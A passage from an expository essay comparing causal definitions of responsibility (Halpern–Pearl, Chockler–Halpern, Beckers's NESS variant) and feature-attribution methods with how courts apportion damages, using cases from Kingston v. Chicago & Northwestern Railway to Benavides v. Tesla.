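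Under all three versions, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, provided that the model includes the hits. In the modified version, we hold "Billy's stone hits" at its actual value, 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, Suzy's stone still hits and breaks the bottle if he doesn't throw.

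The original version needs a longer argument. Suzy passes if we imagine that Billy doesn't throw. Billy fails, although he appears to pass if we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. Part (b) lets us set "Billy's stone hits" back to 0 while Suzy still doesn't throw, and the bottle then survives even though Billy throws.

None of this works if the model leaves out the hits, because its equations are then the same as in case 3. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concludes more generally that a model can identify the real cause in a case of preemption only if it has a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause. He compares this to evidence in court. To show that A's bullet killed the victim and B's did not, a prosecutor might point out that the bullet entered from the left.

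Lending decisions can have the same structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies, and the bank rejects her. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man, because it would have checked her credit, or if her credit had been good, because it would not have checked it. Neither her gender nor her bad credit therefore passes the but-for test, and SHAP tends to split the responsibility between them roughly evenly.

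Adding a variable for "failed a credit check" shows that Alice's gender is a cause of the refusal and her credit is not. Alice did not fail a check, because nobody ran one. If we hold that variable at its actual value and change her gender, the bank approves the loan. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes her credit matter. But if the model contains only gender, credit and the decision, the cause is her gender and credit together. An auditor who could see only applications and decisions would therefore find the two equally involved, even though the bank refused her only because of her gender.

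### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on this one. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1.

In case 2, both inputs get a degree of 1. In case 3, one input has to change before the other matters, so both get 1/2. When Mr B wins 11–0, five other supporters have to switch before a sixth can change the result, so each supporter gets 1/6. When he wins 6–5, each of his supporters can change the result by switching alone, so each gets 1, and his opponents get 0.

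| | Degrees of responsibility | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: AND | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Case 3: OR | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Case 4: Suzy and Billy, with the hits | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Case 5: 11–0 | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | 1 5/6 | 1/11 each |
| Case 5: 6–5 | 1 for each of 6 voters | 6 | 1/6 each |

The Shapley column treats the two throws as the players in case 4.

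The sums vary from 1 to 6, although each row describes a single refusal, broken bottle or victory. A degree of 1 means that changing this factor alone would have changed the outcome, while a degree of 1/6 means that five other changes would have to come first. Because degrees are not portions of the outcome, six voters can each have a degree of 1 for the same victory, and the last row's sum of 6 does not count that victory six times.

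On this view, engineers can use a low degree of responsibility as a sign of redundancy. In Chockler and Halpern's example from software verification, a program has to reach a state with a certain property at least once, and three of its states have that property. Each state gets a degree of 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if any two of them lacked the property.

The degree is less useful when the output is a quantity. We can only calculate it for an outcome that either happened or didn't, so in case 1 we have to choose one. If the outcome is "the risk score was 4", both facts get a degree of 1. If it is "the score was at least 3", the bankruptcy gets 1 and the default gets 0. If it is "the score was above 0", each gets 1/2. No choice gives the obvious answer, that the bankruptcy added three points and the default added one. The first view better serves a customer who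 wants to know why a premium rose by £400.

### Counting the variables that stay fixed

Suzy's degree of 1 depends on Chockler and Halpern counting only variables that are changed from their actual values. Her throw becomes decisive when we hold Billy's throw at 1 and his hit at 0. Those are the actual values, so k is 0 and her degree is 1.

One could object that this imagines Billy, whose aim is perfect, throwing at an intact bottle and missing. Chockler and Halpern suggest that we might exclude such settings as unreasonable. The nearest reasonable alternative is then that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Their introduction gives her 1/2 without mentioning the higher value.

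*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts the degree to the modified definition and does count variables that stay fixed. The degree is 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number held at their actual values. The results for AND, OR and both elections stay the same. In the 11–0 election, any six supporters together are a cause, so each gets 1/6. But Suzy now gets 1/2, because her throw is one variable and Billy's hit, held at 0, is another. Billy still gets 0, so the degrees for the broken bottle sum to 1/2.

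Both figures for Suzy are defensible. A degree of 1 reflects that her stone alone did the damage, and 1/2 reflects that there was a backup. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility for a system with backups should say which rule they used.

The choice of version can matter even more. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated versions, only A's supporters are causes of the victory. Halpern reports Jonathan Livengood's objection that adding a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, makes B's two voters causes of A's victory too. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, the count would be 9–2–8, and a B voter who also moved to C would produce a tie. Because eight other votes must change first, each B voter has a degree of 1/9. A's supporters each have a degree of 1/8, so B's voters are almost as responsible for A's victory as A's own supporters.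 Under the modified version, B's voters get 0, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Responsibility and blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the world works. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for an agent who did not know. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, the average over the situations that the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one:

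degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in situation s) × (probability of s)

Suppose only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

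Chockler and Halpern also work out Suzy's blame when she is unsure what Billy will do. She considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility would be 0.
- The two stones will hit together, so it would be 1/2.
- Her stone will hit first, so it would be 1.
- Billy will not throw, so it would be 1.

The average is 5/8.

Blame can depend on what an agent should have known. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula gives a number for each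 set of beliefs, but the court must decide which set to use.

### Responsibility scores for AI models

Several methods apply the degree of responsibility to AI models. One is ReX, a tool for image classifiers that Chockler developed with other researchers. It divides an image into regions, covers different combinations of them and records when the label changes. A region scores highly if few other regions have to be covered before covering it changes the label. ReX divides the high-scoring regions further and repeats the process to produce a map of responsibility over the image. It then adds pixels, from highest responsibility to lowest, until the classifier gives the original label.

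Images suit this approach because changing one pixel doesn't change another. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define an explanation as a minimal set of values that guarantees the outcome in every situation under consideration and includes at least part of an actual cause. They prove that when the inputs don't affect one another, and some further conditions hold, any set that meets the other requirements also meets the one about actual causes. To explain a label, one then only has to look for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees it.

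For classifiers whose features are all yes or no, the RESP score is Chockler and Halpern's formula. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with four features that returns 0 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first feature alone turns the output to 1, so that feature's score is 1. Changing the second works only if the third and fourth change as well. If no smaller set of extra changes would work, its score is 1/3. The user can also declare that some features, such as an applicant's age, cannot be changed, and the method then has to use combinations of changes to the other features.

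The same score can locate a fault inside a system. Bertossi considers a circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. A broken OR gate would explain the error, but a broken AND gate alone would not. The OR gate therefore gets a score of 1 and the AND gate a score of 0.

Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, give this view an axiomatic basis like that of the Shapley value. They call a set of features a cause if changing them can flip a yes-or-no output and changing only some of them cannot. A feature's responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains it, or 0 if no cause contains it. They prove that it is the only index that satisfies five axioms:

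- Unit efficiency: a feature that can flip the output alone gets 1.
- Null feature: a feature that belongs to no cause gets 0.
- Symmetry: renaming or reordering the features does not affect their scores.
- Minimum size monotonicity: a feature whose smallest cause is smaller never gets a lower score, and features whose smallest causes are the same size get equal scores, even in different models.
- Contraction: merging several features into one never gives the merged feature more than the sum of their separate scores. If together they were the smallest cause for each of them, it gets exactly that sum.

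The formula can be derived by merging features. If k features together form the smallest cause containing each of them, merging them produces a single feature that can flip the output alone, so it gets a score of 1. By contraction, the k separate scores must sum to 1, and by monotonicity they are equal, so each is 1/k. Monotonicity then gives 1/k to every other feature whose smallest cause has k members.

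Contraction replaces the Shapley value's efficiency axiom but retains part of it. In case 3, the two inputs together form one cause, so their scores must sum to 1. In case 2, each input is a cause by itself, so each gets a score of 1, and the two scores need not sum to the total.

However, Biradar and colleagues assume that no feature affects another, and their index, like ReX and the black-box form of RESP, uses only inputs and outputs. This rules out the causal solution to preemption. With only the throws as inputs, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2, as do Alice's gender and credit. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, regards the assumption of independent inputs as an extreme limitation and proves that several quite different causal notions become indistinguishable under it.

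### What the smallest contingency leaves out

The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) explains that a cause's degree of responsibility depends on the size of the smallest change that makes the outcome depend on that cause. The number of such changes does not affect the degree, so the degree can hide large differences between causes.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that approves a loan if the applicant meets any of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets all three. This person would lose the approval only with a lower credit score, a lower balance, and either a different age or a different purpose. The approval therefore has two smallest causes, each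 with three members: credit, balance and age, or credit, balance and purpose. As a result, each of the four features gets 1/3.

Yet the credit score would have secured the loan by itself, while age helps only in combination with purpose. The first view ranks the causes better in this case. With a baseline that meets none of the conditions, the Shapley value gives 5/12 each to credit and balance and 1/12 each to age and purpose.

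One reply is to count causes as well as measure them. The Holler–Packel index, which comes from the study of voting power, counts the causes that contain a feature. Credit belongs to two causes and age to one, so credit scores twice as high. The Deegan–Packel index also counts the causes that contain a feature, but gives smaller causes more weight.

Biradar and colleagues develop another reply, which applies the indices to minimal sets of features that guarantee the outcome instead of sets that could undo it. The approval has three such sets: credit alone, balance alone, and age with purpose. The responsibility index then gives credit and balance 1 each, and age and purpose 1/2 each. This ranking is more sensible, but credit's score has gone from 1/3 to 1 without any change in the model or the applicant. The earlier score measures how hard it would be to undo the approval, while the new one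 measures how few facts were enough to secure it.

### Who chooses the variables?

What counts as a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows this with three models of the forest that either lightning or a match would have set on fire. The fire starts in the same circumstances in all three, but the modified version of the definition identifies different causes. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the cause is the lightning and the match together. If we add separate variables for a fire from lightning only, from the match only and from both, the lightning and the match are each a cause. If we add only the variable for a fire from the match alone, the lightning is the cause and the match is not even part of one.

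Halpern considers this a strength because it shifts the argument to which model best represents the situation, where he thinks it belongs. That is reasonable when the parties can examine the evidence for each model. It is less reassuring when the company that built a system also supplies the model of it, since a choice of variables like the last one above could remove responsibility from a feature the company would rather not discuss.

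Whether something counts as a cause can even depend on the range of values a variable could have taken. Suppose company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 120 kg were needed to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 kg would have been enough, the deaths are overdetermined. If 80 kg were needed, A is a but-for cause. Under the original version, B is then also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if A could have dumped only 0 or 100 kg. Under the modified version, B is not a cause either way, although Halpern notes that for legal purposes we would usually want to call it one. The same problem can arise in credit models, which use many numerical features and thresholds.

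Some cases have identical equations but seem to call for different judgments about causation. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote would have been enough for him to survive, so the equations match those of the forest fire. Most people would call lightning a cause of the fire but would not call the antidote a cause of the man's survival.

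Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A modeller can then use only circumstances at least as normal as the actual ones to show that something is a cause. Poisoning someone's coffee is not normal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. This helps with many examples, but Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can now deny almost any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking.

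### Computing causes and degrees

The definition requires a search through sets of variables, and the number of sets doubles with every variable added. Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under the modified version. Under the original version, the problem is complete for a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP, because part (b) adds a second search inside the first. Computing degrees is also hard, and Bertossi notes that this holds for classifiers even when every feature is binary.

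The computation is easier for some causal structures. Alechina and colleagues study plans in which completing one task never prevents another. They show that finding the causes of a failed plan takes polynomial time, but computing their degrees of responsibility remains NP-complete. If each step also requires all the steps that lead to it, so that the model contains only ANDs, both problems are tractable.

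For large models, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces the search with sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly picks some variables to change and others to hold at their actual values, then averages the effect on the outcome. Under stated conditions, a candidate's exact score is positive if and only if it is an actual cause. In the case of Alice, the method has to hold variables fixed to rank her gender above her credit; otherwise it ranks her credit higher. Sampling can still miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed. The method also requires a causal model, which auditors often lack.

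### Beckers's alternative

The philosopher Sander Beckers defines causes by what was enough for the outcome, rather than by what could have undone it. His definition is a counterfactual version of the NESS test, a legal test for whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under this definition, an actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and at least one other value of that cause would not have made the explanation better.

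A sufficient explanation consists of a set of facts and a chain of variables N that carries their influence to the outcome. The facts must fix the value of every variable in N, whatever happens to the variables outside N. The explanation is good if neither part contains anything unnecessary.

The chain shows people what they need to leave unchanged. In an example from Beckers, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are the initial deposit plus three-tenths of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank says only that the income and deposit are enough, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and then be refused. A full explanation would include savings in the chain, so the applicant would know not to spend them.

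In case 3, x1 = 1 guarantees the refusal whatever x2 is, and x1 = 0 would not, so x1 is a cause. x2 is a cause for the same reason. In case 4, Suzy's throw guarantees that her stone hits and the bottle breaks, whatever Billy does. Billy's throw does not guarantee that his stone hits, because it hits only if hers does not, so his throw is not a cause. Like the original Halpern–Pearl version, this definition makes each input a cause under overdetermination, but it does not require us to imagine circumstances that did not occur.

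Beckers's definition also avoids some of the original version's mistakes. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights when at least two switches match. Suppose the first is at 1 and the other two are at −1. Under the original version, all three settings are causes of the light, because the first would matter if the second were at 1. Under Beckers's definition, only the two matching settings are causes, because they guarantee the light and the first adds nothing. The modified version gives the same result.

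The choice between the definitions often makes no practical difference. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which another definition based on the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples. Beckers's definition also has the antidote problem. It counts the antidote as a cause because the antidote guarantees survival whatever the assassin does, just as it counts lightning as a cause of the forest fire. The definition only separates causes from non-causes, so anyone who wants to say that one voter in an 11–0 victory matters less than one in a 6–5 victory still has to add a measure of degree.

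## Third view: decide who is a cause, then divide by fault

Courts in tort cases also have to separate causes from non-causes. They usually decide only whether each defendant's conduct caused the harm, not how much of a cause it was, and then divide the damages mostly by comparing how badly each person behaved.

A Shapley value combines whether someone is a cause and how large their share of responsibility is into one number. Courts can answer these questions separately, with very different results. Someone can be a cause of an entire injury but owe only a tenth of the damages. A person whose share is a tenth can also end up paying all the damages because the others responsible have no money.

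### Who counts as a cause?

Courts begin with the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives the example of a cricket ground whose owner built a nine-foot wall when it should have been ten feet. If a ball sails over at eleven feet and hits somebody, the injury would not have happened without the cricket, but the owner is not liable because a ten-foot wall would not have stopped the ball either. In attribution terms, the baseline is cricket played behind a proper wall rather than no cricket at all.

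American courts faced overdetermination in a series of railway fire cases. In Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1898), a fire that the railway had negligently started and another of unknown origin together destroyed a property. The Wisconsin court would have awarded full damages if a wrongdoer had started the other fire, and nothing if it had started innocently. In Anderson (1920), a Minnesota case against the same railway, the court asked only whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. According to Lando and Schweizer, the practice of holding a defendant liable even when the other fire was nobody's fault goes back to Anderson.

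The best-known of these cases is Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927). Sparks from a locomotive started a fire, which merged with another of uncertain origin and burned the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have burned it. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for the full loss, reasoning that if two wrongdoers could each escape liability by pointing to the other, the victim would bear the loss. It suggested that it might have ruled differently if the second fire had been natural.

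That reasoning is about who deserves to pay. Timber burns the same way whether a locomotive or lightning started the other fire, so the exception for natural fires can't rest on what the railway's fire did. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US tort law, more cleanly separates who caused the harm from who should pay for it. It treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at that time.

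Courts have not applied this idea consistently. Lando and Schweizer describe a man who died of two bullet wounds, each fatal. His defective body armour failed to stop the bullet to the chest, but even a sound vest would not have stopped the one to the abdomen. His family still won on appeal against the manufacturer. In another case, a company hired out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The brakes would presumably have failed, yet the court did not treat the hire company as a cause. The two results may be reconcilable, because the vest actually failed but the brakes were never used, which makes the second case more like Billy's stone.

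### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which covers all these cases. He built on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and the philosopher John Mackie, and Beckers later adapted the test. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

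In case 3, the applicant's bankruptcy and the bank's lending rule form a sufficient set. Without the bankruptcy, the rule alone does not produce a refusal, so the bankruptcy is a cause. The default is a cause for the same reason. In case 2, the only sufficient set needs both records, so both are causes. In the 11–0 election, any six votes for Mr B form a sufficient set that needs all six, so all eleven of his supporters are causes.

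In the preemption case, Billy's throw would have been enough only if the bottle had still been intact when his stone arrived. It wasn't, so the set of conditions that includes his throw was never complete, and his throw is not a cause. All the conditions for Suzy's stone to break the bottle were present. As with Halpern's definition, reaching this result requires knowing whose stone hit the bottle as well as who threw.

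*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) sorts the harder cases by whether each act was necessary, sufficient or neither. In the Restatement's example, three people separately lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain, and any two of them together push hard enough to send it over the edge. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, but each person belongs to a pair that needs both its members, so all three are causes.

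The test is hard to apply when contributions come in amounts. Suppose 100 units of asbestos are enough to cause a cancer and the victim has inhaled 105. If 21 companies supplied 5 units each, every company is a cause, because it belongs to a group of twenty that together supplied exactly 100 units and would have fallen short without it. But if one company supplied 100 units and another supplied 5, the small supplier is a cause only if we may combine its 5 units with 95 of the other company's and ignore the rest. The Restatement leaves it to future courts to decide whether this is allowed.

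The test also doesn't rank causes. Ferey and Dehez imagine a railway bridge that collapses under a train if there are at least 6 units of extra weight on it. A has left 6 units there, B has left 3 and C has left 3. All three pass the NESS test, although A's load was enough on its own and neither B's nor C's was. This is less of a defect for a court than it would be for an attribution method, because the court divides damages later, using other information.

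### Who pays what?

A court can sometimes divide a harm by causation. If one factory's waste kills the fish in the north pond and another's kills those in the south pond, each factory pays for the fish it killed. A death or a single broken leg is usually an indivisible harm, so the court needs another basis for dividing responsibility.

The Restatement combines causation and fault in a two-step method. The jury first separates the damages into indivisible components, and nobody pays for a component they did not cause. For each component, the jury gives the people who caused it percentages of responsibility that sum to 100. These percentages mainly reflect comparative fault, meaning how careless each person was relative to the others. Jurors may also consider how strong the causal connection was, but they have no scale for measuring it.

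The first step often requires asking what would have happened otherwise. In Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires as he fell, and died. The fall would probably have killed or badly injured him anyway, so the company owed only what his prospects were worth when he touched the wires.

In one case the Restatement uses, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective door latch gives way, and a passenger is thrown out. Suppose the passenger's losses are $100,000, and would have been $40,000 if the door had stayed shut. The driver alone caused the $40,000. The driver and the manufacturer both caused the other $60,000, since it took both a crash and a bad latch. The jury assigns 30% of the responsibility for that part to the driver and 70% to the manufacturer.

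| | Driver | Manufacturer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries with the door shut | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Extra injuries from the open door | $18,000 | $42,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $42,000 | $100,000 |

If the passenger had been careless too, perhaps by not wearing a seat belt, the jury could assign the passenger a percentage of the fault, and the award would shrink by that percentage. Some US states refuse any award to a claimant whose share of the fault is too large.

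The table shows what each defendant should ultimately pay, but the driver may have no money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only their own share. Under joint and several liability, the passenger can collect all of a component from any defendant who caused it, and a defendant who overpays can then claim reimbursement from the others, which is called contribution.

| | Passenger receives, several liability | Passenger receives, joint and several liability |
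|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The driver can't pay | $42,000 | $60,000 |
| The manufacturer can't pay | $58,000 | $100,000 |

If the driver has no money, the manufacturer must pay the full $60,000 for the extra injuries under joint and several liability, and its $18,000 contribution claim against the driver is worthless. The passenger can't recover the other $40,000, because the manufacturer had no part in causing those injuries. If instead the manufacturer can't pay, the driver owes the full $100,000, having caused all the injuries.

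So what a defendant might have to pay is limited by the harm they caused, not by their percentage of fault. A person who caused an indivisible harm caused all of it, and under joint and several liability that person, rather than the victim, bears the risk that a co-defendant goes bankrupt.

English judges have divided damages in much the same way. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, another 2016 paper by Ferey and Dehez, describes Webb v Barclays Bank (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Her hospital negligently advised an amputation above the knee, and she accepted. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and then sought contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone, which the bank had to bear. The remaining £112,008 was for the amputation,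 and the court assigned 25% of it to the bank and 75% to the trust. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose owners were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted after dropping his phone.

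The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant in the trial and did not have to pay the other 67%. Tesla did not have to cover it either, because Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability.

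The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so most of the $243 million was not based on Tesla's 33% share of responsibility. Someone who knew only that percentage would badly underestimate what Tesla has to pay.

The percentages are hard to interpret as amounts of causation. If McGee's inattention and the defect were both but-for causes, the crash was an example of case 2, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and a Shapley value of 1/2. The jury's 67% and 33% match neither, and there is no reason they should if the jury was comparing fault.

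In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also asked the court to vacate the verdict, and listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

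### When nobody knows who did it

In the two-fires cases, the court knows what each fire did, but sometimes a court can't tell who caused the harm. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which of the two guns it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his.

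This case differs from case 3 because only one hunter's pellet reached the eye, whereas both railway fires reached the timber, or at least the merged fire contained both. With full information, the but-for test would identify that hunter. If the hunters split the damages equally, each half reflects a 50% chance of having caused the whole injury.

In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the same court extended the idea to an industry. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. She couldn't identify which of around 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. The court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would owe damages in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

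A company with 10% of the market probably didn't cause her illness. Each patient took one company's pills or another's, so the shares are almost certainly wrong for any single patient. But over many such lawsuits, a company that pays 10% of each claim pays roughly the total for the harm it did, so the shares make sense for the industry as a whole.

British courts had to decide who was responsible for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure. Workers had often breathed asbestos under several employers, and medical science couldn't establish which exposure had caused the cancer. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. In Barker v Corus (2006), it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to that risk. If a man breathed equally harmful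 dust for eight years under one employer and two under another, the employers would owe 80% and 20% of the damages.

Parliament reversed Barker for mesothelioma within months, in the Compensation Act 2006, and made each responsible employer liable for the full compensation. Many of the old employers and their insurers no longer existed, so proportional shares had left dying workers with only part of their compensation. Parliament was deciding who should bear the missing shares, and had no new evidence about which fibres caused which cancers.

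In a preface to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, the economist Bruno Deffains describes the error in splitting a loss when it's uncertain who caused it. If one of two people caused a loss of 100 and each pays 50, the innocent person pays 50 too much and the guilty one 50 too little. Dividing by probability can make these errors smaller or spread them more fairly, but it can't remove them.

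### A share that no rule supplies

Paroline v. United States (2014) concerned restitution for a woman known in court as Amy. She had been abused as a child, and pictures of the abuse had spread across the internet. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed her. A federal statute required him to pay restitution for the losses he had caused, and Amy put her total losses from the trade in her images at almost $3.4 million. Missing facts were not the main obstacle to deciding how much he owed.

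Thousands of people had seen the pictures, so her losses would have been much the same without Paroline. He was therefore not a but-for cause of any identifiable part of them. The trial judge awarded her nothing, but the appeals court held him liable for all her losses, as tort courts do in two-fires cases.

The Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. It accepted that courts sometimes relax the but-for test when many people cause a harm together, but it would not make one possessor pay for what thousands had done. It told judges to order an amount that fits the offender's relative role in causing the losses, neither crushing nor token. They could consider how many other offenders there had been and were likely to be, how many images the offender had, and whether he had distributed them. The majority offered these factors as rough guides, not as a formula.

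Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that no one could work out Paroline's share on this basis, so any figure would be arbitrary. Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have made him liable for the full amount, with payments on a schedule he could manage. The dissents are more convincing about measurement. Two careful judges could apply the majority's factors to the same offender and reach amounts that differ tenfold, and no further evidence about Paroline would show which was right. The majority still had a good practical reason for asking for a number, since the alternatives were to give Amy nothing or to make one man pay for everyone's crimes. In 2018 Congress partly addressed the problem by setting a minimum of $3,000 per offender.

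### Does the Shapley value describe what courts do?

Ferey and Dehez argue that the Restatement's two-step method amounts to calculating a Shapley value. They treat the defendants as players and define the value of a group as the damage its members would have done without the others. In the guardrail case, the driver alone would have done $40,000 in damage, the manufacturer alone would have done none, and the two together did $100,000.

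This game is the sum of two unanimity games, the kind used earlier to prove that only one rule fits the Shapley axioms. One pays $40,000 if the driver is present, and the other pays $60,000 if both parties are. The ordinary Shapley value divides the $60,000 equally, so the driver would owe $70,000 and the manufacturer $30,000. A weighted Shapley value drops the symmetry axiom and divides the $60,000 in proportion to weights. With weights of 30 for the driver and 70 for the manufacturer, the driver owes $58,000 and the manufacturer $42,000, exactly as the jury awarded. The same method reproduces the award in Webb with weights of 25 and 75.

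The match extends to longer chains. Suppose three drivers hit the same car one after another, and the collisions add $30,000, $20,000 and $60,000 of damage, none of which would have happened without the earlier ones. With equal weights, each new layer of damage falls equally on the driver who added it and on everyone before. The third driver pays $20,000, the second $30,000 and the first $60,000. Ferey and Dehez prove that for such chains this is the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

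- The payments sum to the total damage.
- Someone who adds no immediate damage pays the same as the next person in the chain.
- Nobody's payment depends on damage that earlier people did.

They also limit what counts as a fair judgment. Any group of defendants should pay for at least the damage it would have caused alone, and at most the damage that would not have happened without it. They call a division within these limits "unobjectionable". In the guardrail case, the driver must pay between $40,000 and $100,000, and the manufacturer between nothing and $60,000.

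For chains of injuries, the weighted Shapley values are exactly the divisions that lie within these limits. This makes the match with court decisions much less impressive, because some choice of weights would also have fit if the jury had split the $60,000 ten to ninety or put all of it on the driver. The theory requires only that a judgment stay within the limits and that the payments sum to the loss. Ferey and Dehez say openly that the weights come from the jury's view of fault.

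They claim more for the unweighted version, presenting it as an evaluation of each person's causal contribution. We can check this against two of their own examples. In one, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond, and the salmon die if the total exceeds 75. The Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The shares are the same in the bridge example, where the loads are 6, 3 and 3.

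| | Pond: firm 1 | Bridge: person A |
|---|---|---|
| Enough alone for the harm? | No | Yes |
| Would the harm have happened without them? | No | Yes |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The first firm could have saved the salmon by acting properly, whatever the others did, but A could not have saved the bridge. This is the difference between AND and OR again, with three parties instead of two, yet the shares are the same in both cases. That is fine for splitting a bill, because the wrongdoers are paying for something that has already happened and the only question is what is fair between them.

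Ferey and Dehez's defence of linearity is also mainly about how much each party owes. Suppose A and B each discharged enough poison to destroy one fish farm, and B and C each discharged enough to destroy another. Under a linear rule, each of the three owes the same total whether a court hears the two claims together or separately. Litigants would certainly want that, but it is little help in working out how much of a cause B was.

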